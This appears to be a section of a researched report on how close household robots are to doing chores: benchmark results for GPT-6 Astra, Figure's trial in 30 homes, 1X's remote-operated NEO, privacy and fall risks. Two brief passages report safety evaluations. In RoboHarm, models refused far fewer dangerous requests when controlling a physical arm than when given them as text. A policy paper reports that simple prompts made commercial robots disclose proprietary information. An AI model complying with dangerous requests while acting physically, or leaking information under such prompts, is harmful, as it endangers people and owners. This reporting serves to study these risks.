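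The model controlled hands better when it could write a program and practise with it. Zhang and colleagues asked Astra to write a controller for two simulated five-fingered hands at a piano and let it revise the code after each attempt. After 33 attempts, the hands played "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" with an F1 score of 0.902 (F1 accounts for both wrong and missed notes, and a perfect performance scores 1). A controller trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.886 in the same set-up. On an excerpt from a Chopin nocturne, the hands reached only 0.599 after 150 attempts. The "Twinkle" program, unchanged, also played a C major scale well (0.903) but a D major scale badly (0.556). This kind of practice teaches the robot one piece of music, whereas a household robot has to handle things it hasn't practised on.

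With the mobile robot, Astra did better than the policy on unfamiliar work. On kitchen chores that combined steps in ways missing from the policy's training, Astra alone completed 14 of 25 attempts and the policy completed one. On simple chores that the policy had trained on, the policy completed 13 of 25 and Astra completed seven. Over all 75 attempts, the combination of the two completed 29 and Astra alone completed 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The combination also failed at some chores the policy could do. For example, the policy set up a mug at the coffee machine in three of five attempts, but Astra failed every time, with or without the policy.

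Navigation is much closer to solved than tasks that require handling objects. Astra followed written directions to the right place in 92% of attempts on one set of routes and 78% on another, more often than any of the navigation policies Galbot's researchers ran on the same routes. When asked to find an object, it succeeded in 82% of attempts in one set of buildings and 56% in another, but took long detours.

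Astra could not control a humanoid's legs. Each call had to produce 1,625 consistent numbers describing half a second of motion, and none of five attempts reached the end of an obstacle course that a trained planner completed in 13 seconds. When pretrained controllers handled balance and gait, and Astra chose only speeds, headings and hand targets, it beat three published learning methods on 13 of 30 humanoid tasks and reached the benchmark's pass mark on six. It could not get through a door, and it scored zero on the kitchen task. The simulator also gave Astra exact positions, which no robot in a home would have.

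Galbot sells humanoids that run on trained policies, so it has some reason to show that language models need a trained policy. But its data don't consistently support that, since Astra did better without the policy on RoboLab and on unfamiliar kitchen chores.

### Which benchmarks are nearly solved

With demonstrations to study and up to ten times the official number of steps, Astra exceeded 95% on SIMPLE, a set of humanoid tasks, and on three variants of the LIBERO tabletop tasks, including LIBERO-PRO. It reached 87.3% on DexJoCo, a benchmark for robot hands, but did poorly in Galbot's hand tests. Preparation explains much of the difference, because the model had reference movements for each phase of each DexJoCo task and none in Galbot's tests of direct control. The effect of preparation is clearest on SIMPLE, where it raised success on four tasks from 70.8% to 90.8% with no extra steps.

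RoboLab supplies no training demonstrations for systems to prepare with. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra outperformed the other systems on RoboLab but had only moderate success. Galbot scored 98% on ten RoboLab tasks, probably because most of them involve picking up an object with one arm and putting it somewhere.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar contrast when Astra had no preparation. It succeeded in 76% of attempts on RoboTwin 2.0, an established manipulation benchmark, but in only 11.1% on LIBERO-GeoMotion, which they built from the same simulated objects as LIBERO. LIBERO-GeoMotion's instructions are simple, but its movements must combine shifting and turning precisely, so the low score supports the conclusion that the model's difficulty lies in movement.

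BEHAVIOR is the benchmark closest to real housework. It simulates activities that take many steps across a home, such as cooking bacon or canning meat. Astra's success rate there was among its lowest on the 12 benchmarks. The researchers did not extend the official step limit, because it is already long. In one attempt at canning meat, a jar tilted in the robot's grip during the next movement and fell to the floor.

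Even a high score on BEHAVIOR would need careful interpretation. Its bacon task ends in success as soon as every slice is cooked, but burned slices count as cooked, and the robot does not have to turn off the stove. Researchers have shown that simulation can predict how physical robots perform on short tabletop tasks, but they have not yet shown this for long household activities.

### When the simulated world does not pause

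Most of these simulators pause while the model computes its next action. RoboDojo's official step limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of robot motion, but Astra averaged 55 minutes of computing per attempt, more than 40 times the longest limit. Manifold allows five times the human time. If a person needs about 76 seconds for the task, that is a little over six minutes, so Astra would have to run roughly nine times faster even if the motion took no time. With the extended step budget, an average attempt lasted more than three hours.

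The delay also costs money. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that on RoboQuest, another simulated benchmark, an average attempt with Astra covered 10.4 minutes of simulated time, took 53.8 minutes of real time and cost $11.29. Three chores a day at that price would cost about $1,000 a month, twice the rent 1X was asking for its NEO.

Pausing the simulation during model calls completely hides the problem of delay for a robot that has to keep its balance. In Galbot's best attempt at direct control of walking, 30 seconds of motion required 250 calls to the model, averaging 40 seconds each, so the simulated humanoid was paused for about two and three-quarter hours in total. A physical humanoid would have fallen over during the first call unless a separate controller kept it upright.

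*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested Astra without the pause, in a simulated one-bedroom apartment with working taps, burners and appliances. Simulated time kept running while the model computed, and the robot carried on with its previous command. Astra controlled a wheeled humanoid, AgiBot's G2, with no demonstrations, and received requests worded as a resident would word them, such as asking for breakfast.

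In one run, the robot was frying an egg. Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but the decision took 8 seconds, and the burner stayed on until about 90 seconds after the egg was ready. By then the egg had charred. In another, the robot opened the refrigerator to put milk away, then started carrying fruit and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. It kept pushing a tap handle that it needed to turn, and the sink overflowed.

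Not all of these failures come from slowness. The refrigerator door stayed open because the model attended only to the object in hand, and a faster model could make the same mistake. When the robot tried to fetch bacon, it stood where the open door blocked its free arm, instead of stepping to one side as a person would. It let go of the door to reach in, and the door swung shut. The researchers describe only a handful of runs, chosen as examples, and give no success rate.

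Published benchmarks rarely measure how robots cope with a world that keeps changing while their models compute. RT-Safe, a safety benchmark, records collisions in a simulated world of this kind, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, but benchmarks still lack tests with sudden disturbances or faults at set times. Keeping the simulation running while the model computes also makes results harder to reproduce, because scores then depend on the speed of the computers and how busy the model's servers are.

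### The jump between model generations

On RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra succeeded about 25 times as often as GPT-5.5 with the same harness. Counting only complete successes can make a small improvement look like a jump, but partial credit also rose about 25-fold, from 1.13 to 28.97. Anthropic's tests in July 2026 had shown an early sign of this change. According to Zhang and colleagues, frontier models were completing more of the intermediate steps on a LIBERO benchmark, although they finished at most 5.5% of the tasks.

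Trained policies have also improved sharply from one version to the next. The leaderboard that Zhang and colleagues copied includes several pairs of entries that appear from their names to be older and newer versions of the same policy.

| Developer or family | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI general models | GPT-5.5: 0.9% | GPT-6 Astra: 22.5% |
| DM | DM0: 0.05% | DM0.5: 19.3% |
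| Galaxea | G0: 3.0% | G0.5: 14.9% |
| Xiaomi | Robotics-0: 4.2% | Robotics-1: 13.9% |
| Physical Intelligence | π0: 1.5% | π0.5: 6.9% |

Robot learning was therefore already improving quickly on this benchmark before Astra. Astra added a second way to reach similar scores, so a company that wants a better robot may now get part of the improvement by waiting for the next general model.

Two model generations are too few to extrapolate from, and the gain was uneven. From GPT-5.5 to Astra, success rates rose by 30 percentage points on the generalisation tasks but only four on the precision tasks. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that Astra's training data included material about the benchmarks, and nobody outside OpenAI can check. Results from one simulator may also not carry over to others.

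The simulated results also bear on the dispute among Manifold's traders over whether software or hardware is the bottleneck. Grippers don't wear out and cables don't break in simulation, so hardware failures can't explain a 4% success rate on precision tasks or an overflowing sink. In the autumn of 2026, software problems alone were still enough to keep a robot from doing housework reliably.

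## Tests on physical robots and the measurements that would show progress

Unlike the physical world, a simulator can pause while a model computes and signal when a task is complete. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that when researchers hid only the completion signal from two systems on ten simulated RoboDojo tasks, the systems' average scores fell from 83.2 to 63.5 and from 42.0 to 26.1.

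Physical robots also change with use. LIBERO-RIG, a simulated test, imitates faults in camera mounting, calibration, motor response and gripper pads. At the worst setting, the success rate of eight trained policies fell from 93.2% to 50.9%. This partly supports the Manifold traders who blame hardware, because a policy that works on a new robot may fail on the same robot a year later.

### Language models on real arms

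In 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, tested general models on a single robot arm with six joints. The models worked as coding agents, controlling the arm by writing and running code. They took about 30 minutes, mostly for deliberation rather than movement, to do a task that a person finishes in 20 seconds. Manifold's household question allows five times the human time, or 100 seconds for this task, so these systems would have to become about 18 times faster to meet that limit.

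Better scheduling could provide part of the speed-up. One harness lets the model keep reasoning while an earlier command runs. Swapping two T-shaped blocks took 12.5 minutes with this harness instead of 34.7, although the developers ran each task only once and don't attribute all of the time saved to scheduling. A model can also avoid the delay by writing a program in advance that runs without further input from the model, but only for tasks it could prepare for.

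Macesanu and colleagues ran a pilot with GPT-6 Astra on the two-armed robot they had used to test VICTR, their method for showing a trained policy the relevant moment of a demonstration. Astra received the instruction, images from three cameras and the positions of the arms. It first wrote a control program that sent targets to the arms 30 times a second and enforced safety stops, and the researchers then froze the program. During each attempt, Astra planned one to three seconds of movement, looked at the result and planned again. The pilot used the easiest and the hardest of the researchers' 16 tasks, putting a square on a peg and sorting items into containers.

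| Controller and task | Attempts | Whole task completed | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, eight unfamiliar tasks | 80 | 6.2% | 28.9% |
| π0.5 shown a similar-looking moment | 80 | 15.0% | 42.1% |
| π0.5 shown the matching stage (VICTR) | 80 | 23.8% | 55.5% |
| Astra, square on peg, no demonstrations | 5 | 20% | 40% |
| Astra, square on peg, ten demonstrations | 5 | 20% | 50% |
| Astra, sorting, with or without demonstrations | 5 each | 0% | 4.4% |

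One success in five attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%, so the peg results don't show whether Astra or the trained policy is better. The sorting result is more informative, because Astra finished none of ten attempts and rarely got far. Astra always identified the right objects, and when it knocked the peg out of place, it detected the change and reached further. Its mistakes were in grasp angles, heights and distances. The π0.5 figures come from many more attempts, but all in one room.

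Other physical tests of Astra had similar results. Zhou and colleagues found that it succeeded 40% of the time overall without task-specific training. It reliably picked things up and put them down, but failed every attempt at some tasks that required exact alignment and sometimes used unsafe grips. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* covered eight robot configurations, including a wheeled robot and a humanoid. Astra was good at tabletop grasping but struggled with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. It moved the camera to get the view it needed for its next action. Extra steps had roughly tripled its success on simulated RoboDojo, but they were much harder to use on physical robots, where safety rules, mechanical limits and real-time operation restrict how often the robot can try again.

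These rates are lower than the 80% or more that Leet and colleagues reported for most of their physical set-ups. The difference is probably due mostly to the choice of tasks and partly to the harness. In *CaP-X*, a framework for controlling robots through code, a model given programming building blocks designed by people succeeded 76% of the time on a real Franka arm, a common laboratory robot, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*.

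In RoboHarm, six general models refused 72% of dangerous requests given as text, but only 18% when they were controlling a physical arm.

### Grippers and fingers

Two-fingered grippers have proved more capable than some specialists expected. The creator of a set of challenges for humanoids included tasks he thought would require a sense of force, such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he said he had "wildly underestimated what's possible with vision-only and simple manipulators". eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test* describes more of the company's videos, including one of a robot washing a frying pan with soap and another of a robot opening a thin plastic bag that blocks its wrist cameras. The company says its robots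 worked autonomously in all the videos.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* nevertheless describes insertion as hard to do robustly with vision alone. Both accounts can be right, because a video shows that the robot can do the task but not how often it succeeds with other keys and locks.

The key-turning task is evidence against Rodney Brooks's view that fine contact work depends on touch. It is weaker evidence about whether robots need human-like hands, because a gripper can hold the key in a fixed grasp while the arm turns it. Fingers are most useful when an object has to move within the hand, as when a person turns a coin to fit a slot.

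For that kind of movement, the best-documented results still come from simulation, such as Galbot's test, in which Astra could barely keep a cylinder turning. Touch data may help. In another simulation study, adding touch readings to an agent's demonstrations raised its average success on four tasks from 15.75% to 24.00%.

A convincing physical test of fingers would require the hand to turn or regrip an object without putting it down, and would compare its time with a person's. Lighting a match, a task from Roland Johansson's laboratory, would be a good choice. A woman with numbed fingertips needed roughly 28 seconds, so a robot hand that repeatedly lit matches in under 28 seconds would beat a person without fingertip sensation at one task. A robot could fail this test and still be a good household robot, since robots with grippers also count under Manifold's question.

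### Shared tests and outside examiners

Most laboratories and companies test their own robots. *RoboArena* (2025) spreads the testing over a network of evaluators, who choose the scenes and tasks. An evaluator runs two policies without knowing which is which, says which one did better and explains why. Software then combines the comparisons into a ranking.

The blind comparison removes one source of bias, but a ranking doesn't show how often any policy succeeds. A policy that drops the cup in nine attempts out of ten still ranks above one that drops it every time. The essay *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* also notes that RoboArena uses a single type of arm, mostly to pick up and place objects, and has few evaluators for its many policies. It concludes that robotics still has no equivalent of the public arenas that rank chatbots.

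RoboChallenge lets developers run their policies remotely on standard robots. Its tests showed that results for the same task vary with the person who sets up each trial. A tester who places a cup slightly closer to the gripper can change the success rate without meaning to.

Laboratories could rank some policies more cheaply in simulation than on physical robots. NVIDIA says that the rankings in its simulated benchmark RoboLab correlate strongly with RoboArena's physical ones. If so, a laboratory can use simulation to choose between policies, but it still needs physical trials to learn how often the chosen one works. When the Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model with single-task specialists, it ran 1,800 physical trials and 47,000 simulated ones, according to Epoch AI.

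Most organizations that test robots have a stake in the results. Nvidia helped build the RoboArena benchmark and also competed on it, losing first place to the start-up Spirit AI, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. A start-up listed by the investor Y Combinator claims that no independent group runs continuous physical benchmarks. It exaggerates, since it hopes to sell them, but it is right that laboratories mostly test in-house. Public bodies may eventually provide independent tests. In the spring of 2026, the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA offered a test benchmark for humanoids, and the US standards agency NIST proposed another, according to The Robot Report's *AGIBOT holds World Challenge 2026 to see how AI models perform* (2026).

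### The Robot Intelligence Index

Playground Research's Robot Intelligence Index combines results from many benchmarks, simulated and physical, into one rating per model. It started with 16 benchmarks and had 22 by 4 November 2026. It uses a Bradley–Terry model, which can also rate chess players and sports teams. Each model i has a strength s_i, and the probability that model i beats model j is s_i / (s_i + s_j). A model with twice the strength of another should therefore beat it two times out of three. The index fits the strengths that best explain all the results together.

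The index weights each benchmark by the independence of its evaluators multiplied by the repeatability of its scores. For example, a benchmark rated 0.5 for independence and 0.8 for repeatability would have a weight of 0.4, so its results would affect the ratings less than half as much as those of a benchmark with full marks. The index also repeats the calculation on resampled results and reports the range that contains a model's rank in 90% of the repeats.

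Even so, 23 models rank in the top three on at least one benchmark, and 13 of them rank in the bottom half on another. One reason must be that the benchmarks test different abilities. Even within RoboDojo, Astra did far better than the trained policy DM0.5 on altered scenes but far worse on precision. Chance also plays a part, and the number of entrants may too, since third place out of six is only about average.

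A Bradley–Terry model gives each robot model a single strength score, so it can't represent one that is excellent at one kind of work and poor at another. For a household, the index is useful mainly for excluding weak models. It doesn't show whether the top-ranked model will wash a household's dishes reliably for a week, because a model can beat all its rivals and still fail most of the time.

### Long runs reported by companies

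Companies publish longer runs than laboratories do, usually on one kind of work. DYNA Robotics' clients accepted 99% of the towels its robots folded. At sites that had supplied no training data, its newer model Dyna-2 met the customers' acceptance criteria 87% of the time. That failure rate is about 13 times as high, although the two figures may cover different jobs. DYNA has also demonstrated a later version, Dyna-2.1, doing an hour-long sequence of work in a laundry room.

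Figure reports 200 hours of parcel sorting and a four-minute run in which its humanoid unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher. Humanoids in factory pilots have worked shifts of up to ten hours, but the companies have not disclosed how many interventions the robots needed. Without that number, shift length is little evidence of autonomy. A company could report ten hours of operation even if its robot needed rescuing every ten minutes, or about 60 times in the shift.

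### Four levels of delegated work

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes measuring progress by how much responsibility a person can hand over to a robot, and uses breakfast to illustrate the four levels.

| Level | Example | Where robots stand |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | Pick up a cup and check that it is in the hand | Works in unstructured settings |
| Task | Make and serve coffee | Works for some narrow tasks |
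| Workflow | Prepare breakfast for four | First demonstrations, each by one company |
| Standing role | Manage breakfast every day around the household's schedule | No reported case in an unstructured setting without human repair |

A workflow, unlike a single task, requires coordination. To make breakfast for four, a robot has to time the eggs and toast, cook both on one stove, and change the plan if somebody comes down early. In a standing role, it also has to remember who eats what from day to day and keep working after each breakfast is over.

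A robot does not reach the framework's highest level just by running for a long time. An automated materials laboratory ran for 17 days and made 36 of its 57 target compounds, but in a structured space with a restricted set of procedures. Under the framework, developers should therefore specify the starting conditions, the permitted help and the evidence of completion before a test. A long run does not count if a person keeps repairing the plan.

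Manifold's household question is mostly about tasks, since it requires at least five complete chores. Doing laundry from sorting to putting away is closer to a workflow, as is the requirement to learn a household's routines. Levine's forecast of a robot that runs a home entirely on its own by 2030 describes a standing role, two levels above what robots now do with any reliability.

### What to measure

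Success in unseen homes is the share of whole chores that a robot completes in homes that supplied no training data, without engineers adapting it to each home. Sunday Robotics, a developer of household robots, claims 99.1% on this measure for folding laundry. A report should give the number of homes as well as the number of attempts.

Repeat success, written pass^k, is the probability that all of k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks. It can distinguish a robot that reliably does a few tasks from one that does many tasks unreliably. Suppose one robot always succeeds at five of ten chores and always fails at the other five, while a second has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at any chore. Both have an average success rate of 50%, but an owner could plan around only the first. Over five attempts, the first robot's repeat success is still 50%, while the second's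 is about 3%.

Time between interventions should count remote help as an intervention. This measure favours slow robots. At Manifold's failure limit, a robot needs one rescue per 20 chores, or about every 13 hours of work if a chore takes 40 minutes. A robot that takes twice as long would reach 27 hours with the same failure rate, so reports should also give chores per intervention. Automatic monitors that stop the robot and call for help could make matters worse. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites an analysis in which even an idealised monitor is worth using only if its false-alarm rate stays below about 2% to 3.3%.

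A fair test of speed compares a robot's total elapsed time, including the model's deliberation, with the time an ordinary person takes for the same chore. Task length is a separate measure. The research group METR rates software agents by how long a skilled person needs for the longest tasks the agents complete at a given success rate. By 2026 the best agents had passed ten hours at a 50% success rate, but their task lengths at 80% were several times shorter. Using a robot's own running time instead of a person's would greatly overstate the difficulty of the work, because a robot can take half an hour to do what a person does in 20 seconds.

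| Measure | Latest evidence | What Manifold's question requires | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in unseen homes | 99.1%, folding laundry only (Sunday, company test) | 95% on average over at least five chores | Independent testers in homes the company did not choose |
| Five successes in a row | About 50% at new sites, calculated from Dyna-2's 87% | About 77%, if every chore succeeds 95% of the time | Outside laboratories repeating each task |
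| Time between interventions | None in about 200 hours of parcel sorting (Figure, company report) | About 13 hours, with 40-minute chores | Customers or auditors with access to full logs |
| Time relative to a person | About 90 times for general models (Artificial Analysis); about 5 times for folding towels (company robots) | At most 5 times | Any outside tester with a clock |
| Task length in human time | About 20 seconds (Artificial Analysis); a dishwasher run of four minutes in robot time (Figure) | Probably half an hour or more for a full load of laundry | A group that first times skilled people, as METR does |
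| Level of delegated work | Task, with first workflow demonstrations | Task, with parts of a workflow | Testers who fix the conditions in advance |

All the values that meet Manifold's requirements come from the companies that make the robots, and each covers a single job. Artificial Analysis, the only independent evaluator in the table, found much weaker performance, but it tested general models rather than the companies' specialised policies. An independent test of a specialised robot on several chores would therefore be more useful than another company-reported result on a single chore.

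Such a test could be fairly small. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends, as a minimum, a fixed time budget, an operator at the emergency stop throughout and a person who judges the physical result instead of relying on the model's own output. Under those rules, an examiner could have a robot do five chores three times each in each of 20 unfamiliar homes, or 300 attempts in total. If the attempts were independent, eight or fewer failures would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 5%. At 40 minutes per chore, the test would take 200 hours of robot time.

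## Trials, sales and safety of robots in private homes

Figure has come closest to such a test, with a trial of its own robot. On 17 September 2026 it published results for Helix 2.5, a model that controls its Figure 03 humanoid, from 30 homes where the company had collected no data. The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts at three chores, a whole-task success rate of 56%. Robot makers mostly publish videos of successes, so a count that includes failures is unusual and much more informative.

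### Figure's trial in 30 homes

A robot that makes one bed well may fail at the next, which could be lower, have a heavier duvet or stand closer to the wall. Physical Intelligence, in *π0.5* (2025), called adapting to such differences the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility or dexterity. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two robots tidy a bedroom together in two minutes, but Helix 02, Figure's previous model, largely avoided the problem by relying on data from the places where the robots would work.

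Figure first trained a base model for Helix 2.5 on Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday things, gathered through a smartphone app and wearable cameras, according to Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. It then tuned a separate version for each chore on data from other locations. The training therefore covered tidying, folding and bed-making, but not in these homes or with these toys, towels and bedding.

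Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote on X that the company rented the homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robot worked with the beds and sofas already there. Staff scattered toys over floors and furniture, dropped towels haphazardly and messed up the beds. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore, and as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The counts in the table come from 박정환's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean programming forum, and most of the rules come from Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026).

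| Chore | What the robot had to do | Time limit | Success without Index | Success with Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | Put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | Fold four towels, corners within an inch, and put them in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Put two pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed and smooth the duvet | 1 minute per pillow and per side | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
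| **All three** | | | **35 of 420 (8%)** | **237 of 420 (56%)** |

Both versions had the same design and the same chore data, and Figure evaluated them blind, so Index almost certainly caused the sevenfold difference. The version without Index was a weak baseline, though, because it started from random values. A fairer baseline would have started from a general vision-language model, as Helix 02 did. Figure did compare Helix 2.5 with Helix 02 on one task. Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much chore-specific data, even though it was tested in unfamiliar homes and Helix 02 was tested where it had trained.

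Tidying has the lowest success rate mainly because it has the most parts. If the robot had the same, independent chance of success with each toy, a 40% success rate over 14 toys would mean it handled each toy correctly about 94% of the time. The same calculation gives about 89% for each towel. To tidy a room 95% of the time, the robot could fail on only one toy in about 270, compared with one in 16 now.

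At three chores a day, a robot with Figure's overall success rate would need about nine rescues a week, compared with one a week at Manifold's 5% failure limit. The robot would complete five chores in a row only about 6% of the time. If it noticed every failure and each new attempt had the same chance of success, allowing up to four attempts per chore would raise its success rate to 96%. But a duvet that catches behind a headboard will probably catch again on the second attempt, and each retry takes more time.

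Figure's rule was in one way stricter than a family would be, since most parents would not call for help over one toy left under the sofa. Manifold's question would probably not count that as a failure either. In other ways the trial was easier than daily life. The homes were rentals, the robot carried nothing fragile, and in one video a person handed it the basket, according to 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). The three chores are also a small part of housework, and none involves water, heat, food or a pet.

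The trial's time limits were generous. In Figure's videos, the robot tidied a living room in about a minute and a half but took over five minutes to fold four towels. If a person needs 15 seconds per towel, the robot's folding time was just over Manifold's limit of five times the human time. At that human pace, the trial's limit of 12 minutes for four towels is 12 times the human time, so some of the 87 successful rounds may have been too slow to count on Manifold.

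Nobody outside Figure has checked the results, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have not been peer reviewed. Adcock posted about four hours of video, but at the demonstration's pace the successful towel rounds alone would last more than seven, so viewers can have seen only some of the attempts. Thirty homes is still a much better sample than most robot studies have, because the attempts were spread out, with fewer than five per chore in each home on average. But all 30 are rentals in one part of California, where homes may well be roomier than a typical city flat.

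Figure expects more data to improve the robot. Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, according to Леви, or about 2,100 years of video a year. That is roughly four hours a week for each of the 86,000 contributors, which is plausible. At a constant rate, Figure would need almost 50 years to collect the 100,000 years of experience in Ken Goldberg's estimate. In an experiment, Figure trained four models on amounts of Index data that spanned an eightfold range. It used the smaller models to forecast the largest one's error in predicting movements, and the forecast missed by only 0.54% of the range of errors. This suggests that the models will keep getting better at predicting movements, but Figure didn't measure how many more beds the robot would make with twice the data. The company cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to Market Business News' *Physical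 AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

### NEO and its rivals

Figure does not sell a household robot, but 1X began taking orders for one, NEO, on 28 October 2025. 1X (2026) says it sold its entire first year of production, more than 10,000 robots, within five days. Customers reserve a robot with a refundable $200 deposit. If every early buyer paid only that, 1X collected about $2 million for robots with a full price of $200 million, so the orders are better evidence of curiosity than of sales.

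1X planned to deliver the first robots to US customers in 2026, with subscriptions later and other countries from 2027. In April 2026, the robots leaving its new factory in Hayward, California, were going to the company's laboratory and to internal home tests. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that the factory is already making robots but describes the first owners' robots in the future tense. 1X wants to make 100,000 robots by the end of 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotics startup plans to build 10,000 home robots in California* (2026). That is more than the 60,000 humanoids that the research firm SAG expects all makers combined to ship in 2026.

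NEO is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and has a soft body in a knitted suit. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that its hands have touch sensors, control their grip force and resist water, but that the hardware still needs reliable autonomy before it can do everyday chores. 1X's videos show the robot taking a cup from a person and carrying it to the kitchen, watering a plant and putting dishes away by itself. At first, owners' robots will do only basic tasks alone, and 1X will block cooking completely.

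Independent accounts describe NEO as much less autonomous than the videos suggest. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, the robot can do things like open a door alone, but anything longer than 30 seconds is probably too much for it. In a Wall Street Journal reporter's test in 2025, NEO did nothing autonomously, according to Fortune (2025). An operator in a virtual-reality headset steered it throughout. It took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. Putting three items in a dishwasher took about five minutes, as Dobré noviny's *Naloží umývačku riadu a poskladá bielizeň* reports.

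These times bear on the dispute among Manifold's traders over whether software is the only bottleneck. A person controlled NEO during the chores, but if people take 20 seconds to put three items in a dishwasher, NEO was about 15 times slower, which is three times Manifold's limit. The controls may have slowed it more than its body did. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* points out that consumer headsets don't let an operator feel whether a surface is soft or hard. A good policy that used NEO's touch sensors could be faster. The test is more than a year old, and 1X may have made the robot faster since.

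Sunday Robotics trains its wheeled robot, Memo, on data from gloves that people wear while doing chores. The company has used the gloves in more than 500 households, according to Sacra's investment research page *Figure's Home-Data Strategy*, which also mentions a user trial planned for late 2026. That trial will be the first real test of Sunday's claim of 99.1% success at folding laundry in unseen homes. If the claim holds up, Sunday is well ahead of Figure, whose robot succeeded at 62% of its towel rounds.

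The Chinese company UniX AI also wants to sell a home humanoid, the Panther, for chores such as making breakfast and cleaning rooms (Abdullahi, *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*). People can already buy Unitree's humanoids for their homes, but the company tells customers that most tasks will require remote operation to train the robot, according to BGR.

The NESS suggests that a robot that only does laundry could be cheaper, safer and more reliable than an android. It could not satisfy Manifold's question, but if families bought it instead, companies like 1X would have fewer customers to pay for developing a general robot.

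### What remote operation changes

1X calls its remote-control service Expert Mode. The owner books a session for a task that NEO can't yet do, such as preparing the house for a dinner party, and gives the operator access by voice or through an app. The operator, a 1X employee in the United States, sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head and moves its body with a headset. Lights around NEO's ears change colour while a person is in control. Owners can also steer the robot from anywhere with their own headset.

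The service is expensive to provide. If an operator costs 1X $25 an hour, a subscriber's $499 a month covers about 20 hours of an operator's time, or 40 minutes a day, leaving nothing for the robot. At the pace of the Wall Street Journal's test, an operator would put 24 items in the dishwasher in 40 minutes. If 10,000 owners each booked an hour a day, 1X would need 1,250 operators working eight-hour shifts every day, about six times the number of people who worked at its factory in April 2026. A human cleaner on the same wage would finish several times faster, so remote chores make economic sense only if operators soon become unnecessary or 1X hires them in countries with lower wages.

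1X also gets training data from each session, which is probably the main reason it offers the service. Its founder, Bernt Børnich, describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 provide data from their homes so that the robot can improve. Sharing is voluntary, and 1X promises that NEO will work without it. If 10,000 robots each recorded an hour a day, they would collect as much data in one day as Generalist was adding in a week in late 2025, and from far more varied homes. However, the recorded movements would be slow and cautious, because the operators can't feel what the robot touches. NEO's touch sensors could still record the contact, which would make the data more useful than video alone if Rodney Brooks is right about the importance of touch.

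To protect privacy, 1X promises to blur people in the operator's view and lets owners mark rooms that the robot may not enter. SMARTmania points out that blurring a face does not hide the letters on the kitchen table. A robot that may not enter the bathroom also can't clean it. Some defenders compare the robot to the cleaners and plumbers people already let into their homes, which is fair for the booked sessions, but the robot's camera stays in the house afterwards.

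A robot with cameras and microphones that moves around the house also collects data between sessions. *Embodied AI: Emerging Risks and Opportunities for Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper, warns that mobile robots can observe people far more closely than a smart speaker or a fixed camera can. It also cites research in which simple prompts made commercial robots disclose proprietary information. A hacked NEO would let an intruder see inside the house and physically act there.

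Remote operation also makes customer satisfaction weak evidence of a household robot's autonomy, because an owner who comes home to clean dishes may be satisfied whoever steered the robot. On Manifold's question, though, a remote rescue counts as a failure, and if BGR's 30-second limit is roughly right, NEO would complete none of the listed chores by itself. Reviewers would need logs that show when an operator was connected, and only 1X is sure to have them.

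The people who would benefit most from a household robot are often least able to step in when it fails. 1X hopes that NEO will someday help care for the elderly, but an owner who can't bend down can't pick up a toy the robot leaves behind. For such owners, a remote operator may be worth keeping permanently. The evidence on care robots mostly concerns other kinds of help. Market Business News describes a 2025 review of 41 studies that found benefits for depression and quality of life, along with concerns about usability and safety.

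### Falls, misuse and safety rules

A legged humanoid needs constant small motor corrections to balance, so it falls if its power fails, while a robot on a wide wheeled base stays upright. In the Wall Street Journal's test, NEO nearly fell while closing the dishwasher, even with its power on and a person steering it.

The speed at which a toppling robot hits the floor depends on its height, not its weight. If a rigid pole of length L topples from upright with its base in place, its top hits the floor at √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a pole as tall as NEO, that is about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. A robot that bends its knees as it falls would land more slowly. A heavier robot falls with more energy, so NEO's 30 kg weight and soft covering give it a safety advantage over the larger humanoids on the market, which weigh 65 to 80 kg and would hit a child with more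 than twice the energy.

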